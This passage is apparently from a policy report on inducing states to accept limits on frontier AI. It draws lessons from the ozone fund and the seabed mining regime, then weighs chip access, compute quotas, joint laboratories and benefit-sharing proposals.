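DeSombre rejects the common explanation that the treaty succeeded because cheap substitutes for CFCs already existed. The American chemical company DuPont had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when international limits looked likely. Competitively priced alternatives for some uses appeared in 1988, but many others cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. Companies developed them because the treaty guaranteed customers. Cheap substitutes therefore do not explain the original agreement, but by the time China and India joined, both countries could expect industry to have alternatives for most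 uses.

China's later refusal to limit methyl bromide, a pesticide, shows that cash was not enough without a substitute. Cash had helped persuade China to give up CFCs when it paid for a replacement that did the same job. The treaty's members added methyl bromide in 1992. Zhao and Ortolano found that China had still not ratified that amendment about a decade later, although it could not get further money for demonstration projects until it did. The environment agency wanted to ratify, but the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly objected because China had no commercially viable alternative to the pesticide.

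India's fear of dependence also proved partly justified. Parties to the London agreement promised to transfer the best available substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions", but private companies owned much of the technology. Development Alternatives, an Indian organisation, complained in its 1997 paper *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* that Indian producers could not get a licence to make HFC-134a, a replacement coolant. Without a licence, they could not apply for money to convert their factories.

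### What recipients did after joining

China's use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew at first. In 1996 its production was 94% above its own voluntary target and its consumption 65% above. The treaty allowed this growth until 1999, when the first binding limit for developing countries took effect, and China met that limit. By 2011 developing countries had cut their use of these chemicals by over 87%, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012).

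The delay gave countries a reason to expand before they cut back. A government that increased production in the 1990s would have a higher baseline when the freeze began, and could expect the fund to pay for converting more factories. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The rules permitted this at the time, but the committee later stopped such payments. It also refused to pay for converting or closing any plant built after August 1995.

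### Training and national offices

Training was a small part of the original offer. The fund's first annual budget included about $1.5 million for courses and workshops, less than 3% of the $53.3 million donors were to contribute that year. In the official record of the London debate, developing countries demanded money and technology, but not training. The fund later supported national ozone offices in 143 countries.

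Chinese officials came to value this help. The director of China's ozone office considered training government, local and customs officials essential to carrying out the treaty. By 1999 the office had more than 40 staff, half of them temporary, while the whole environment agency had about 200. Its officials gained equipment, foreign travel and control over grants, so they had a personal interest in making the treaty work.

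A shared AI institution might create similar allies inside a ministry, which would help keep a country in the agreement. But the Chinese office owed much of its influence to the money it distributed to industry. An institution that offered only courses would give its allies less to bargain with when other ministries objected to the limits.

### Counting the cost of restraint

The amended treaty describes the amount of money needed as "predictable". Officials could count the factories that used CFCs and get prices for new equipment. A converted factory still made refrigerators, so nobody had to put a value on living without them. Most of the costs also ended when the conversion was complete.

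Even so, the two sides could disagree widely about a country with only a few producers. When India negotiated the closure of its CFC production, the donors would pay no more than $59 million, while India had lowered its demand to $101 million. They settled on $82 million, according to India Environment Portal's *To fix the hole*. That was about $3,600 for each tonne of annual production, compared with $3,000 for China.

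For frontier AI, a committee could calculate the cost of converting a data centre, retraining its staff or leaving chips idle, but not the income and military advantage a government would lose by forgoing a system that nobody has yet built. A less capable model would not fully replace a more capable one, and the loss could grow each time the members tightened the cap. A government could claim almost any figure for that loss, and an auditor would have no factory or price list to check it against.

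Payments for measurable costs might still help persuade a middle power that had already started building data centres to accept limits. The ozone fund's experience suggests setting a cut-off date before negotiations begin, so that a government cannot get a larger payment by starting another data centre.

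## Revenue shares, training and a common company for seabed mining

The ozone fund paid costs that officials could count, whereas the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention offered developing countries a share in deep-sea mining, an industry that has still not begun commercially. It promised them part of the revenue, compulsory transfer of technology, training, and a jointly owned mining company called the Enterprise. In 1994 governments rewrote these terms to satisfy industrial states that had refused to join. The Convention is a useful test because it shows which promises survived once the states that had to keep them objected.

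Most of the countries that would benefit from the seabed mining arrangement had no means of mining the deep sea, so they gave up little by agreeing not to do it alone. The benefits were therefore not a reward for restraint in the usual sense. The industrial states had to accept the limits and also supply the benefits. An AI agreement could put the United States and China in the same position if it required them to cap AI training and also share revenue.

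### How the common system would have worked

Nodules, which are lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie on the ocean floor outside every country's jurisdiction. The Convention treats them as the common heritage of mankind and puts mining under the control of the International Seabed Authority, an organisation in Jamaica to which all parties belong. The 1982 text, published by the United Nations, allowed both private contractors and the Enterprise to mine, and required the contractors to find sites for the Enterprise.

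A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over all its data on both. The Authority then had 45 days to choose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company could mine the other. Because the Authority chose first, the company had good reason to divide the area fairly. The Enterprise would get a surveyed site without paying for the survey.

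The Enterprise would also need machinery, so every contractor had to promise to license its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not find an equivalent on the open market. If another firm owned the technology, the contractor could not use it without that firm's written assurance that it would do the same. These duties would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

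Contractors would pay the Authority $1 million a year until mining began, and could then choose between two ways to pay. One was a charge on the value of the metal, at 5% for ten years and 12% afterwards. The other combined a lower charge with a share of profits that rose with the return on investment. If a contractor had recovered the $1 billion it spent developing a mine, and then made $250 million from mining in a year, the Authority would take 35% of the first $100 million, 50% of the next $100 million and 70% of the last $50 million. That comes to $120 million, nearly half the profit, in addition to the charge on the metal.

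Contractors also had to train people from developing countries and include them in the work at sea. A ceiling on seabed nickel production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. The Authority would reserve 38,000 tonnes under the ceiling for the Enterprise.

### Why the industrial states refused

In January 1982, President Reagan set six conditions for American support of the treaty (*Statement on United States Participation in the Third United Nations Conference*). Among other things, the treaty should not deter mining and should give states a say that reflected their interests and financial contributions. He ruled out any compulsory transfer of private technology.

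The conference adopted the treaty in April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982), by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group in Washington, reports that Venezuela, Turkey and Israel joined the United States in voting no, and that most industrial countries in Western Europe and the Eastern bloc abstained. France, Canada and Japan voted in favour. In July Reagan (1982) announced that the United States would not sign. He pointed out that the states that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60% of the world's output.

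His objections were about control as much as money. Amendments could bind the United States without its approval, and future American miners had no assured access to sites. He objected that some provisions would deter mining but did not single out the revenue share, so how much it mattered is unclear. He also accepted that demand for the metals did not yet justify mining and that nobody knew when it would. The United States therefore refused the seabed terms when the profits were at least as distant as those from AI. That is a reason to doubt the argument, sometimes made by advocates of sharing AI profits, that companies will sign early because giving up distant profits costs them little today.

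Most of the treaty suited the United States. Browne (2002), in *The Law of the Sea Convention and U.S. Policy*, explains that it guaranteed passage through more than 135 straits that wider territorial waters might otherwise have closed, which was valuable to the American navy. That guarantee could have made the mining rules worth accepting, but American opponents of the treaty argued that the country already had these rights under customary international law, which applies even to states that have not signed. If they were right, passage added almost nothing to E in the participation test, because members could not deny it to non-members.

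### What the 1994 agreement changed

UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar opened new consultations in 1990. Browne attributes their progress partly to a wish for universal membership and partly to the spread of free-market ideas. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a revision by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. This revision, the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), overrides the original mining rules wherever the two conflict.

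| Subject | 1982 terms | 1994 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mining sites | Authority reserves half of each site | Same, but the contractor has first refusal on a joint venture there |
| Technology | Compulsory licensing to the Enterprise | Purchase on the open market, with help from contractors on request |
| The Enterprise | Member states finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it must begin with joint ventures |
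| Revenue | Fixed charges and profit shares of up to 70% | Rates similar to those for mining on land |
| Production | Ceiling based on nickel demand | No ceiling |
| Training | Duty on every contractor | Same duty |

The revision also gave the industrial states a stronger veto. The Authority's 36-member Council now votes in groups, and three of the four members that represent large consumers of the metals can block most decisions. One of those four seats is reserved for the United States, if it wants it, because it had the largest economy when the Convention took effect.

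President Clinton sent the package to the Senate in October 1994, and George W. Bush's administration also supported it, but the Senate has never approved it. The United States took part as a provisional member until 1998 and then lost its seats. Other industrial states did respond to the new terms, with Germany joining in 1994, Japan and France in 1996, and Britain in 1997. But developing countries had given up much of what the 1982 text promised them without securing the United States, whose objections had done most to shape the revision. The founders of an AI institution could make the same mistake if they weakened its benefits to please Washington before they knew whether the Senate would consent.

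### Why training survived

Training probably survived partly because it cost the industrial states little. Contractors pay for it, and Reagan did not object to it in either of his statements. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, because the rule on dividing sites also survived, and under it a company gives up half of the area it has surveyed. The industrial states seem to have objected more to equipping and financing a competitor than to sharing the seabed. The 1994 terms also made the rule easier to accept by letting a contractor apply for the reserved half if the Enterprise has not done so after at least 15 years.

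Timing also helps explain why anyone received training. A contractor must provide training while it explores, but owes royalties only when it produces metal. Guidance from the International Seabed Authority requires the Authority and the contractor to agree on the training programme before they sign an exploration contract, and to give it the same priority as any other part of the work. Developing countries therefore receive training whether or not the industry ever makes a profit. An AI agreement could copy this by making a training programme part of the licence for a large data centre, instead of paying for courses out of later profits.

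### What developing countries have received

The training programme is small. The International Seabed Authority (2025) awarded certificates in December 2025 to 69 trainees from developing countries, after a year of voyages, fellowships, online courses and other training. The International Atomic Energy Agency has arranged many times that number of fellowships and visits in a single year. The Authority's *Selection of candidates for training programmes under plans of work for exploration* (2026) records 29 people chosen for eight contractors' programmes before the July meetings, and six more places to be filled during the meetings.

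Some of the training places are also short. The International Seabed Authority (2026) advertised two with a Japanese contractor, for about 21 days on land in Japan, and candidates from Ghana and Kenya came first in the selection. According to the Authority's *Contractors' training programme*, such places are meant to provide the operational expertise to take part in seabed mining. Until mining starts, trainees can use that expertise only in exploration or in related fields such as marine geology.

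Developing countries have received no mining royalties, because no contractor has begun commercial production. The Authority is also supposed to have a fund to help countries whose mines on land lose business to seabed mining, but the fund can draw only on contractors' payments and voluntary contributions. The Enterprise has never mined. The 1994 agreement left its functions with the Authority's staff, who study metal markets and assess possible joint ventures. The Council need not consider making the Enterprise independent until it approves another operator's commercial mine or receives a proposal for a joint venture with the Enterprise.

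The reserved sites have attracted more interest, though not in the way planned in the 1982 text. Nauru and Tonga sponsor two companies, NORI and TOML, to explore such sites, and both companies belong to a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. The two countries could earn fees if mining starts, but the Canadian firm controls the technology and would presumably keep most of the profit.

Even the rules for commercial mining are unfinished. Under the 1994 agreement, a state whose company plans to apply to mine can give the Council two years to finish them. Nauru did so in 2021, and the Council missed the deadline. It delayed the rules again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Center for Biological Diversity, an American campaign group, reports in *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining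 Moratorium* (2026) that there are 31 exploration contracts, but that more than 40 governments support a moratorium because of the environmental risks. These include Brazil and Mexico, although a moratorium would postpone any revenue for developing countries.

### Mining without the treaty

The United States is preparing to let companies mine international waters under its own law. The Metals Company applied in 2025 for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has certified the exploration application, and conservation groups sued over that decision in September 2026 (the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). The company expected a decision on both the licence and the permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology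 News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reports that the areas companies claim under American law are now comparable in size to those the Authority has licensed.

In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) argues that customary law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution from seabed mining. He separates this duty from the treaty's rules for dividing the wealth, which are harder to apply to a country that never accepted them. A company with an American permit might therefore pay the Authority nothing.

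This weakens the Authority's bargaining position before anyone has mined. A company accepts royalties, training duties and the loss of half its site because it wants an exclusive right to the other half. If Washington can grant a right that banks and customers trust, the Authority has much less to offer. The Metals Company is also contesting the Authority's powers from inside the system, through NORI and TOML. They have brought the first contested case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). An AI developer that had to share its revenue could similarly challenge the rules at home while looking for a host country outside the agreement.

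### A claim on future AI profits

In 2020 researchers at the University of Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, defined as those above a set percentage of world output. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, cite the clause as an example of sharing AI's benefits deliberately instead of leaving their distribution to the market. The pledge was voluntary and placed no obligations on governments, but a treaty could offer a similar share to states that accept limits.

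A hypothetical example shows how little such a share might be worth to a government when it signs. Suppose treaty members receive 20% of any AI company's annual profit above 1% of world output. With world output at $120 trillion, a company that made $2.2 trillion would owe $200 billion. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is $25 each, or $1.25 billion a year for a country of 50 million. But its finance ministry might put the chance of such profits at 5%, and the chance that the company would then pay at 50%. On those odds, the offer is worth about $31 million a year, and the country would have to accept the limits long before any money arrived.

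Companies would also have many ways to reduce what they owed. The seabed negotiators foresaw that a contractor that refined its own metal could report most of its profit at the refinery, so the 1982 text generally counted at least a quarter of its total profit as coming from the mine. Metals have market prices that help separate these profits, but an AI developer that also sells advertising and cloud computing could keep disputing which of its profits came from AI. A treaty could count all of the developer's profits, but the company might then split into several firms that each stayed below the threshold, or spend the money on new data centres before it became profit.

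The company's home government could block the payment by taxing the windfall first or forbidding the transfer on security grounds. Clare and colleagues expect companies to resist sharing profits and governments to be reluctant to divert resources. By then, a state that had given up its own frontier programme would have little to bargain with.

Later proposals try to give recipients something more secure than a promise. Besides the AI Growth Bond, Clare and colleagues mention a multilateral fund. A fund that already owns shares in AI companies, as the bond would, does not depend on companies honouring a pledge. It could also stop paying any government that broke the limits, which makes dividends easier to withdraw than training. But someone has to buy the shares. If the leading developers were worth $5 trillion in total, a 1% stake would cost $50 billion, about fifty times the ozone fund's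 record three-year budget. A rich potential host such as the United Arab Emirates can also buy shares for itself without signing anything, so it would gain little by joining the fund.

Paying members out of AI profits would also give them a reason to oppose tighter limits, because a lower cap on compute could reduce those profits and therefore their income. Brazil and Mexico can support a moratorium on seabed mining fairly easily because they have never received royalties from the mining. A government that relied on AI dividends to pay for its schools might find it much harder to support limits on AI.

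Recipients have reason to doubt that the money would come. Wiaterek and Snoeij write that earlier attempts at benefit-sharing have had mixed results and rarely reduced imbalances of power. In global health, for example, poorer countries that provide genetic material for research usually do not receive the resulting products. A government that knew this history would put q, the probability of delivery, well below one half.

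A modest charge on AI companies' current sales would be more believable than a large share of future profits. Several industrial states that had rejected the seabed treaty's 1982 terms joined once it promised rates in line with ordinary mining, which suggests that they objected more to the size and conditions of the payments than to paying at all. Such a charge would raise far less than a large profit share might, but the first payment could arrive within a year, while members could still restart their own programmes if it did not come.

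## Compute, model access and joint laboratories in proposed AI agreements

Recent proposals for AI agreements offer advanced chips as the main reward for joining. Chips already exist and a new member could have them within months, which avoids the worst problem with seabed royalties. But a government could use the same chips to train the systems it had promised not to build.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is an early proposal for a coalition, probably led by the United States, that would regulate AI safety at home, stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and share benefits among its members, partly to make up for the burden of regulation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed two more detailed arrangements, a Secure Chips Agreement to restrict chip exports and a joint project in which the United States and its allies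 would train frontier models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scholefield and colleagues compare several other proposals that would create a joint laboratory.

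| Proposal | What members get | What they give up | Who can cut them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | A share of AI's benefits | Unregulated AI development | The coalition |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Permission to import the best AI chips | Frontier training without outside checks | The chip-exporting states |
| Allied project | Use of a shared model, older chips, consultation | Money, resources and eventually their own frontier projects | The United States |
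| Draft superintelligence treaty | The right to hold AI chips | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | The United States and China together |
| Joint laboratories | A part in frontier work | The right to do that work at home | Depends on the founding treaty |

### Permission to import chips

The proposed Secure Chips Agreement copies the link between the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. An international AI agency would check whether a state properly supervises its frontier developers, for example by requiring risk assessments before large training runs and independent tests afterwards. Exporters would sell the best chips in quantity only to states that passed, but would reconsider a refusal if a state's supervision improved. Only a handful of governments would need to run the system, because the hardest steps in making the chips take place in the United States, Taiwan,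 the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Belfield proposes an agency that would promote and supervise frontier AI without capping training. A member would therefore give up secrecy and some speed but keep its programme, which is far easier to accept than a binding limit. Even if many states joined, that would not show that they would also accept a cap.

Whether the chips are an inducement depends on what a state can already buy. China cannot buy the best American chips, so joining the agency would give it a route to them. But Belfield thinks China would probably stay out because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. Belfield also names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent new conditions on access they already had.

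Belfield expects being cut off from new chips to hurt a state quickly, because chips go out of date within months or years and so are hard to stockpile. This is true in an open race but would be less true under a cap on training, because a state with four-year-old chips would not fall far behind if nobody else could train anything larger. A strict limit on frontier AI would therefore weaken the main penalty for breaking it.

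### The allied project

Members of the allied project would have to contribute more. They would help pay for a very large data centre in the United States and provide other resources, such as Dutch and East Asian chip manufacturing, British and Canadian researchers, or cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In return, their citizens could use the shared model over the internet, or a licensed organisation in each country could hold a copy and adapt it. The project would get priority or perhaps exclusive access to the newest chips and would pass older ones on. Private and national frontier projects could eventually merge into it.

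Members would probably have no vote. Belfield expects the United States to consult them but make the decisions itself, with American security services guarding the site. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's financial contribution affects how much technology it receives and how soon it gets aircraft. A less encouraging precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States denied them access to the weapon after the war.

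A country like France would gain fairly little from this. The allies would have some bargaining power because the United States needs their factories and machines. Belfield suggests they could threaten to start a project without the Americans, but he doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would risk losing American protection against China.

The best argument for joining a shared institution is cost. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier data centre would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which few allies could afford alone. A government that cannot afford to develop frontier AI gives up little by joining, but for the same reason its restraint adds little to anyone's safety.

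### A treaty that only members could hold chips under

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, was trained with about three times that many. Training above 10²² operations would need approval, and the treaty would stop some research on better algorithms and chips. Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) at a declared site open to inspectors.

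Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, non-members could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, so they describe permission to hold chips as a positive incentive to join. It is positive only compared with the treatment of outsiders, who would face sanctions if they worked towards superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack. A government that already owned a large data centre would be joining to keep it. This might well persuade the government to join, but as a means of control rather than an inducement.

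Excluded countries could still rent chips in a member's data centre or use existing models over the internet, unless the members blocked this too. A health ministry that only wants an AI service for its hospitals would therefore lose little by staying out. Blocking this access would make membership more valuable, but it would also deprive hospitals of AI services in countries that pose no danger.

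The United States and China would initially make up the whole executive council and pay the regular budget. The council would act by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself, but any other member could lose its chips if the two agreed it had broken the rules. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty over a similar inequality. Scher and colleagues leave room for more states on the council, and a middle power might value a seat more than any chips.

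### Laboratories with a monopoly

Three of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would allow some frontier training, but only in a joint laboratory. Tolga Bilge proposes a laboratory with a monopoly on training above 10²³ operations, which would also study how to keep AI under control. Training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would be illegal for everyone. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would give a multinational consortium the sole right to train above 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would set the boundaries by judging risk instead of counting operations.

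These joint laboratories would both encourage states to join and serve as a means of control. Members take part in work that is forbidden everywhere else, so membership is valuable only while the ban holds. If another state began the same work at home, membership would lose much of its appeal just when the agreement most depended on it.

The limits also affect how exciting the work would be. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, just under Bilge's ceiling. Better algorithms would make a new model of that size more capable than GPT-4, but researchers would still be joining a laboratory that could barely exceed a scale the companies passed years ago. A university in a middle power might be delighted with that, but a leading American or Chinese developer would see it as a step backwards.

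Robert Trager and colleagues propose market access as a reward instead. An international organisation would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The ozone treaty used a similar threat. The restrictions would put the most pressure on countries that export AI products but have small home markets, and much less on the United States or China.

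### How a compute quota could work

None of these proposals guarantees each member a fixed amount of compute. They mostly give members permission to buy chips, which is of little use to a government that cannot afford them. A quota would solve that problem, but the founders would have to decide how to divide the chips.

If the members pooled 100,000 H100s and divided them by share of world population, a country of ten million people would get about 125, worth roughly $4 million at 2025 prices. A rich potential host could buy that many without signing. The members could instead give the most chips to the states that gave up the most computing capacity. This would direct the chips to the states whose restraint matters, but the members would need a cut-off date, like the ozone fund's, to avoid rewarding a government for building a data centre just before it signed.

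They would also have to decide what the chips could be used for. The obvious permitted uses would be running existing models in hospitals, schools and tax offices, and training small or specialised models. A quota could follow the rules in the draft superintelligence treaty, under which medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could exempt safe projects in areas such as medicine.

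The members could not control use just by keeping each quota small. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, 1,600 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in about a week. Those chips would have cost roughly $50 million in 2025, which is not much for a national quota. To keep a member from reaching the 10²⁴ cap within a year, the others would have to limit it to about 32 chips, too few to persuade any government to change its AI policy.

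Inspectors would therefore have to check what the chips were doing. Operators could declare each job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to verify the declarations. Engineers could also connect the chips with slow cables, so that the chips could still run models but large-scale training would be impractical, at least with the methods of 2025. A member could still run a capable model to do AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models were good enough at research for this to matter much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a quota would now need rules on running them as well.

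A quota would also become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a member could do with its original chips what would have taken nine times as many at the start. Their proposal would restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason.

A supplier could cut off rented computing time the same day, but chips on the recipient's territory are much harder to withdraw. Under the draft treaty, a departing state would give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large clusters or disable them under supervision. A government leaving to build a frontier system would have a strong reason to refuse, and sanctions or force might then be the only options left. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop unless another party regularly renewed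 their digital certificate, but this feature would take time to develop.

Rented time for running approved models is thus the safest kind of quota. But cloud companies already sell something close to it, so E, the value that a state can get only by joining, would mainly be a discount and a guarantee of supply. The guarantee could matter a lot to a country that feared a shortage or an export ban. A potential host would probably want far more, including chips in its own territory and permission to train models on them, and that kind of quota is the most likely to spread the capability that the agreement limits.

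### How sharing technology can intensify a race

Supplying technology to a rival can be dangerous even if the rival never breaks a rule. In 2022, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled races for risky technologies and found that sharing technology can make a race more intense. A simpler, invented case shows one way this could happen. It assumes that a state can finish sooner by skipping safety tests, and that a disaster would harm both states.

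Suppose the leading state is twelve months ahead of its rival and testing takes six months. Finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth 0, but a disaster leaves each state with −100 instead. A tested system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and an untested one has a 20% chance. The leader will finish first even if it tests and the rival does not. Its expected payoff is 96 if it tests and 60 if it doesn't, so it tests.

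Now suppose the leader shares technology that cuts its lead to three months. If the leader still tests, the rival can finish first by skipping its own tests. The rival's expected payoff would then be 60, compared with −2 if it tested and came second. The leader anticipates this and skips its tests too, because its expected payoff would be −20 if it tested and the rival did not. The chance of disaster rises from 2% to 20%, although neither government has become more reckless.

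Sharing the gains, by contrast, can make testing the better choice for both sides. Suppose the lead is still three months, but the winner must give 40% of the prize to the loser. If the leader tests, the rival can now expect about 37 from testing and coming second, and only 28 from rushing to win. The leader also does better by testing as long as the rival does. But the rival would rush if it thought the leader had less than about a 77% chance of keeping the promise to share, even if the rival would keep that promise itself after winning.

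Better safety research could also help by making testing faster. If testing took two months instead of six, the leader could finish it within its three-month lead and would have no reason to skip it. A shared institution would therefore make this race safer if it sped up testing, but more dangerous if it only helped the weaker side catch up.

In real races, governments do not know exactly how far ahead they are, second place is usually worth something, and a rival might catch up through espionage anyway. In this example, a smaller lead would do no harm if inspectors could reliably prevent both states from skipping tests, which is a reason to have inspections working before states share any technology.

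### Would a rival stop only for power?

Benefit-sharing is when one state gives another some of the gains from AI without much changing the balance of power between them, whereas power-sharing does change that balance. Supervised access to a model that the owner can switch off is a benefit, while a copy of the most advanced model, unrestricted compute or a veto over the next training run gives the recipient power. The difference is partly a matter of size, since a large enough irrevocable payment also makes a country more powerful.

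Some people doubt that benefits alone would persuade a rival near the frontier to stop. Washington could, for example, ask Beijing to halt while American companies continued, and offer a share of the resulting medicines and profits in return. China would then be relying on a country that was growing stronger every month and might eventually be able to withhold that share without consequences. In the participation test, K would be enormous, and q, the chance of delivery, would be lowest when the benefits were most valuable. It is hard to think of a benefit large enough to make up for that.

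The argument for offering states a share of frontier AI in return for limits is much weaker if both sides stop developing it. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. In return, each received matching limits, inspections and data from missile tests, but no weapons. A few hidden warheads would not have changed the balance between two countries that each kept thousands, whereas a single hidden training run might change the balance in AI. The two governments would therefore need stronger assurance than they had in 1991, perhaps including a veto over each other's large training runs, which would itself be a form of power.

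A rival that knew it had lost might also settle for benefits. Belfield suggests that a state with no hope of winning could accept American dominance, negotiate or threaten to escalate, and a generous offer could make negotiation look best. But Finke estimates that China is only about seven months behind, which gives it no reason to think it has lost. On this evidence, China would probably want power in return for stopping alone, but might stop in return for proof that the United States had stopped too.

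### Coercion and broken promises

A supplier that offers AI's benefits only to countries that follow safety rules also gains a means of coercing them. Dennis and colleagues warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that a powerful state could push a weaker one into policies against the weaker state's interests. They point out that a government with geopolitical aims may welcome this leverage, while one that wants technological independence will fear it.

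That tension is especially awkward for compute. A supplier that can switch off a quota within a day can respond quickly to a secret training run, but it can also do so over a trade dispute or an unwelcome vote at the United Nations. A treaty could list the only permitted grounds for suspension and require an independent finding first. It could also spread the machines across several countries so that no single government could shut a member out. Each safeguard would make the quota more attractive to cautious governments but slow the response to real violations.

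A supplier might also fail to deliver the promised compute. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states' strategic aims could make them reluctant to share, as American export controls on chips show. To make its promise more credible, the supplier could place money with a neutral third party, which would pay the recipient if the compute never arrived. The two sides could also proceed in small steps. A potential host might idle its data centre without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the benefits stopped. That would protect the host, but it has the same weakness as the arrangement at Fordow, where Iran kept its centrifuges and later restarted them.

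These devices work only while penalties can deter the supplier from breaking its commitments. If the supplier used AI to become so strong that no penalty could hurt it, it could forfeit the deposit and ignore the treaty. Limits on the supplier's own AI systems would protect recipients better than any financial guarantee.

### What a joint laboratory could offer the two leaders

The United States and China both have money and researchers, though China is short of the best chips. Neither has a reliable view of the other's work or a say in it. A joint laboratory might provide both.

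Belfield thinks a joint laboratory with China is neither feasible nor desirable. CERN and the International Space Station brought rivals together mainly for science, but frontier AI matters much more militarily, and working side by side would make it easier to steal. Instead, the allied project could tell China when a training run would take place, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, and could share edited versions of the safety tests. Belfield adds that a surprise attack would be harder to plan in secret if several governments and companies were involved. Chinese officials might not find this very reassuring, since the governments would all be American allies and would decide what to leave out of the information they shared.

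The draft superintelligence treaty would let each side observe the other's AI training more closely without a shared laboratory. American and Chinese inspectors would be present wherever a member trained a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. They could read the code and data but not take storage devices away, and both would have to approve the run in writing before it began. This would expose fewer valuable secrets than inspecting frontier work, because the models would be fairly small. It would not rule out a hidden site, so Scher and colleagues also rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at 24 hours' notice. The council would have to approve each of these short-notice inspections by consensus.

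A joint laboratory with the exclusive right to do frontier work might make hidden projects easier to notice. Scher and colleagues think only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. If most of them worked in one place, each government could see who was missing. But the staff would also learn the same methods, and the American lead would shrink or disappear. If the laboratory then broke up, the two countries would begin a much closer race than the one they had left, and they would be more tempted to skip safety tests.

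The two governments could avoid much of this danger by limiting a joint laboratory to safety tests and inspection equipment. Their planned talks already cover testing methods, and they have reason to develop the equipment together because neither would trust a monitoring device that only the other had built. Such a laboratory would offer little that either country could not produce alone, so it would hardly raise E. It could raise D, the reduction in a country's own risk, much more by making the other's restraint believable. For the invented frontier developer, a rival's restraint was worth 300, and everything the institution offered was worth 5.

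Such a laboratory could help develop secure monitoring built into chips, which Scher and colleagues think could take another two to five years. Until it is ready, the United States and China would each have to let the other's inspectors work inside its data centres.

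## What AI capacity programmes offer now and what recipient governments ask for

Since 2025, China, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and the United Nations have all announced or proposed training, money or technology to help other countries with AI, and none has asked for limits on frontier AI in return. A shared institution that did ask for limits would have to compete with these offers.

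### The organisation in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, is the nearest thing yet to a shared AI institution. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November.

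SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 WAICO members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Members include Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya and South Africa. The United States and India are not listed, nor are Britain, France, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, all plausible hosts for frontier AI. SESEC says most members still have limited technological capabilities.

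The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China became the first when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved it on 6 November. No other member had ratified it in the nearly four months since the ceremony. Parliaments are slow, so this is only weak evidence that membership is a low priority for the other members.

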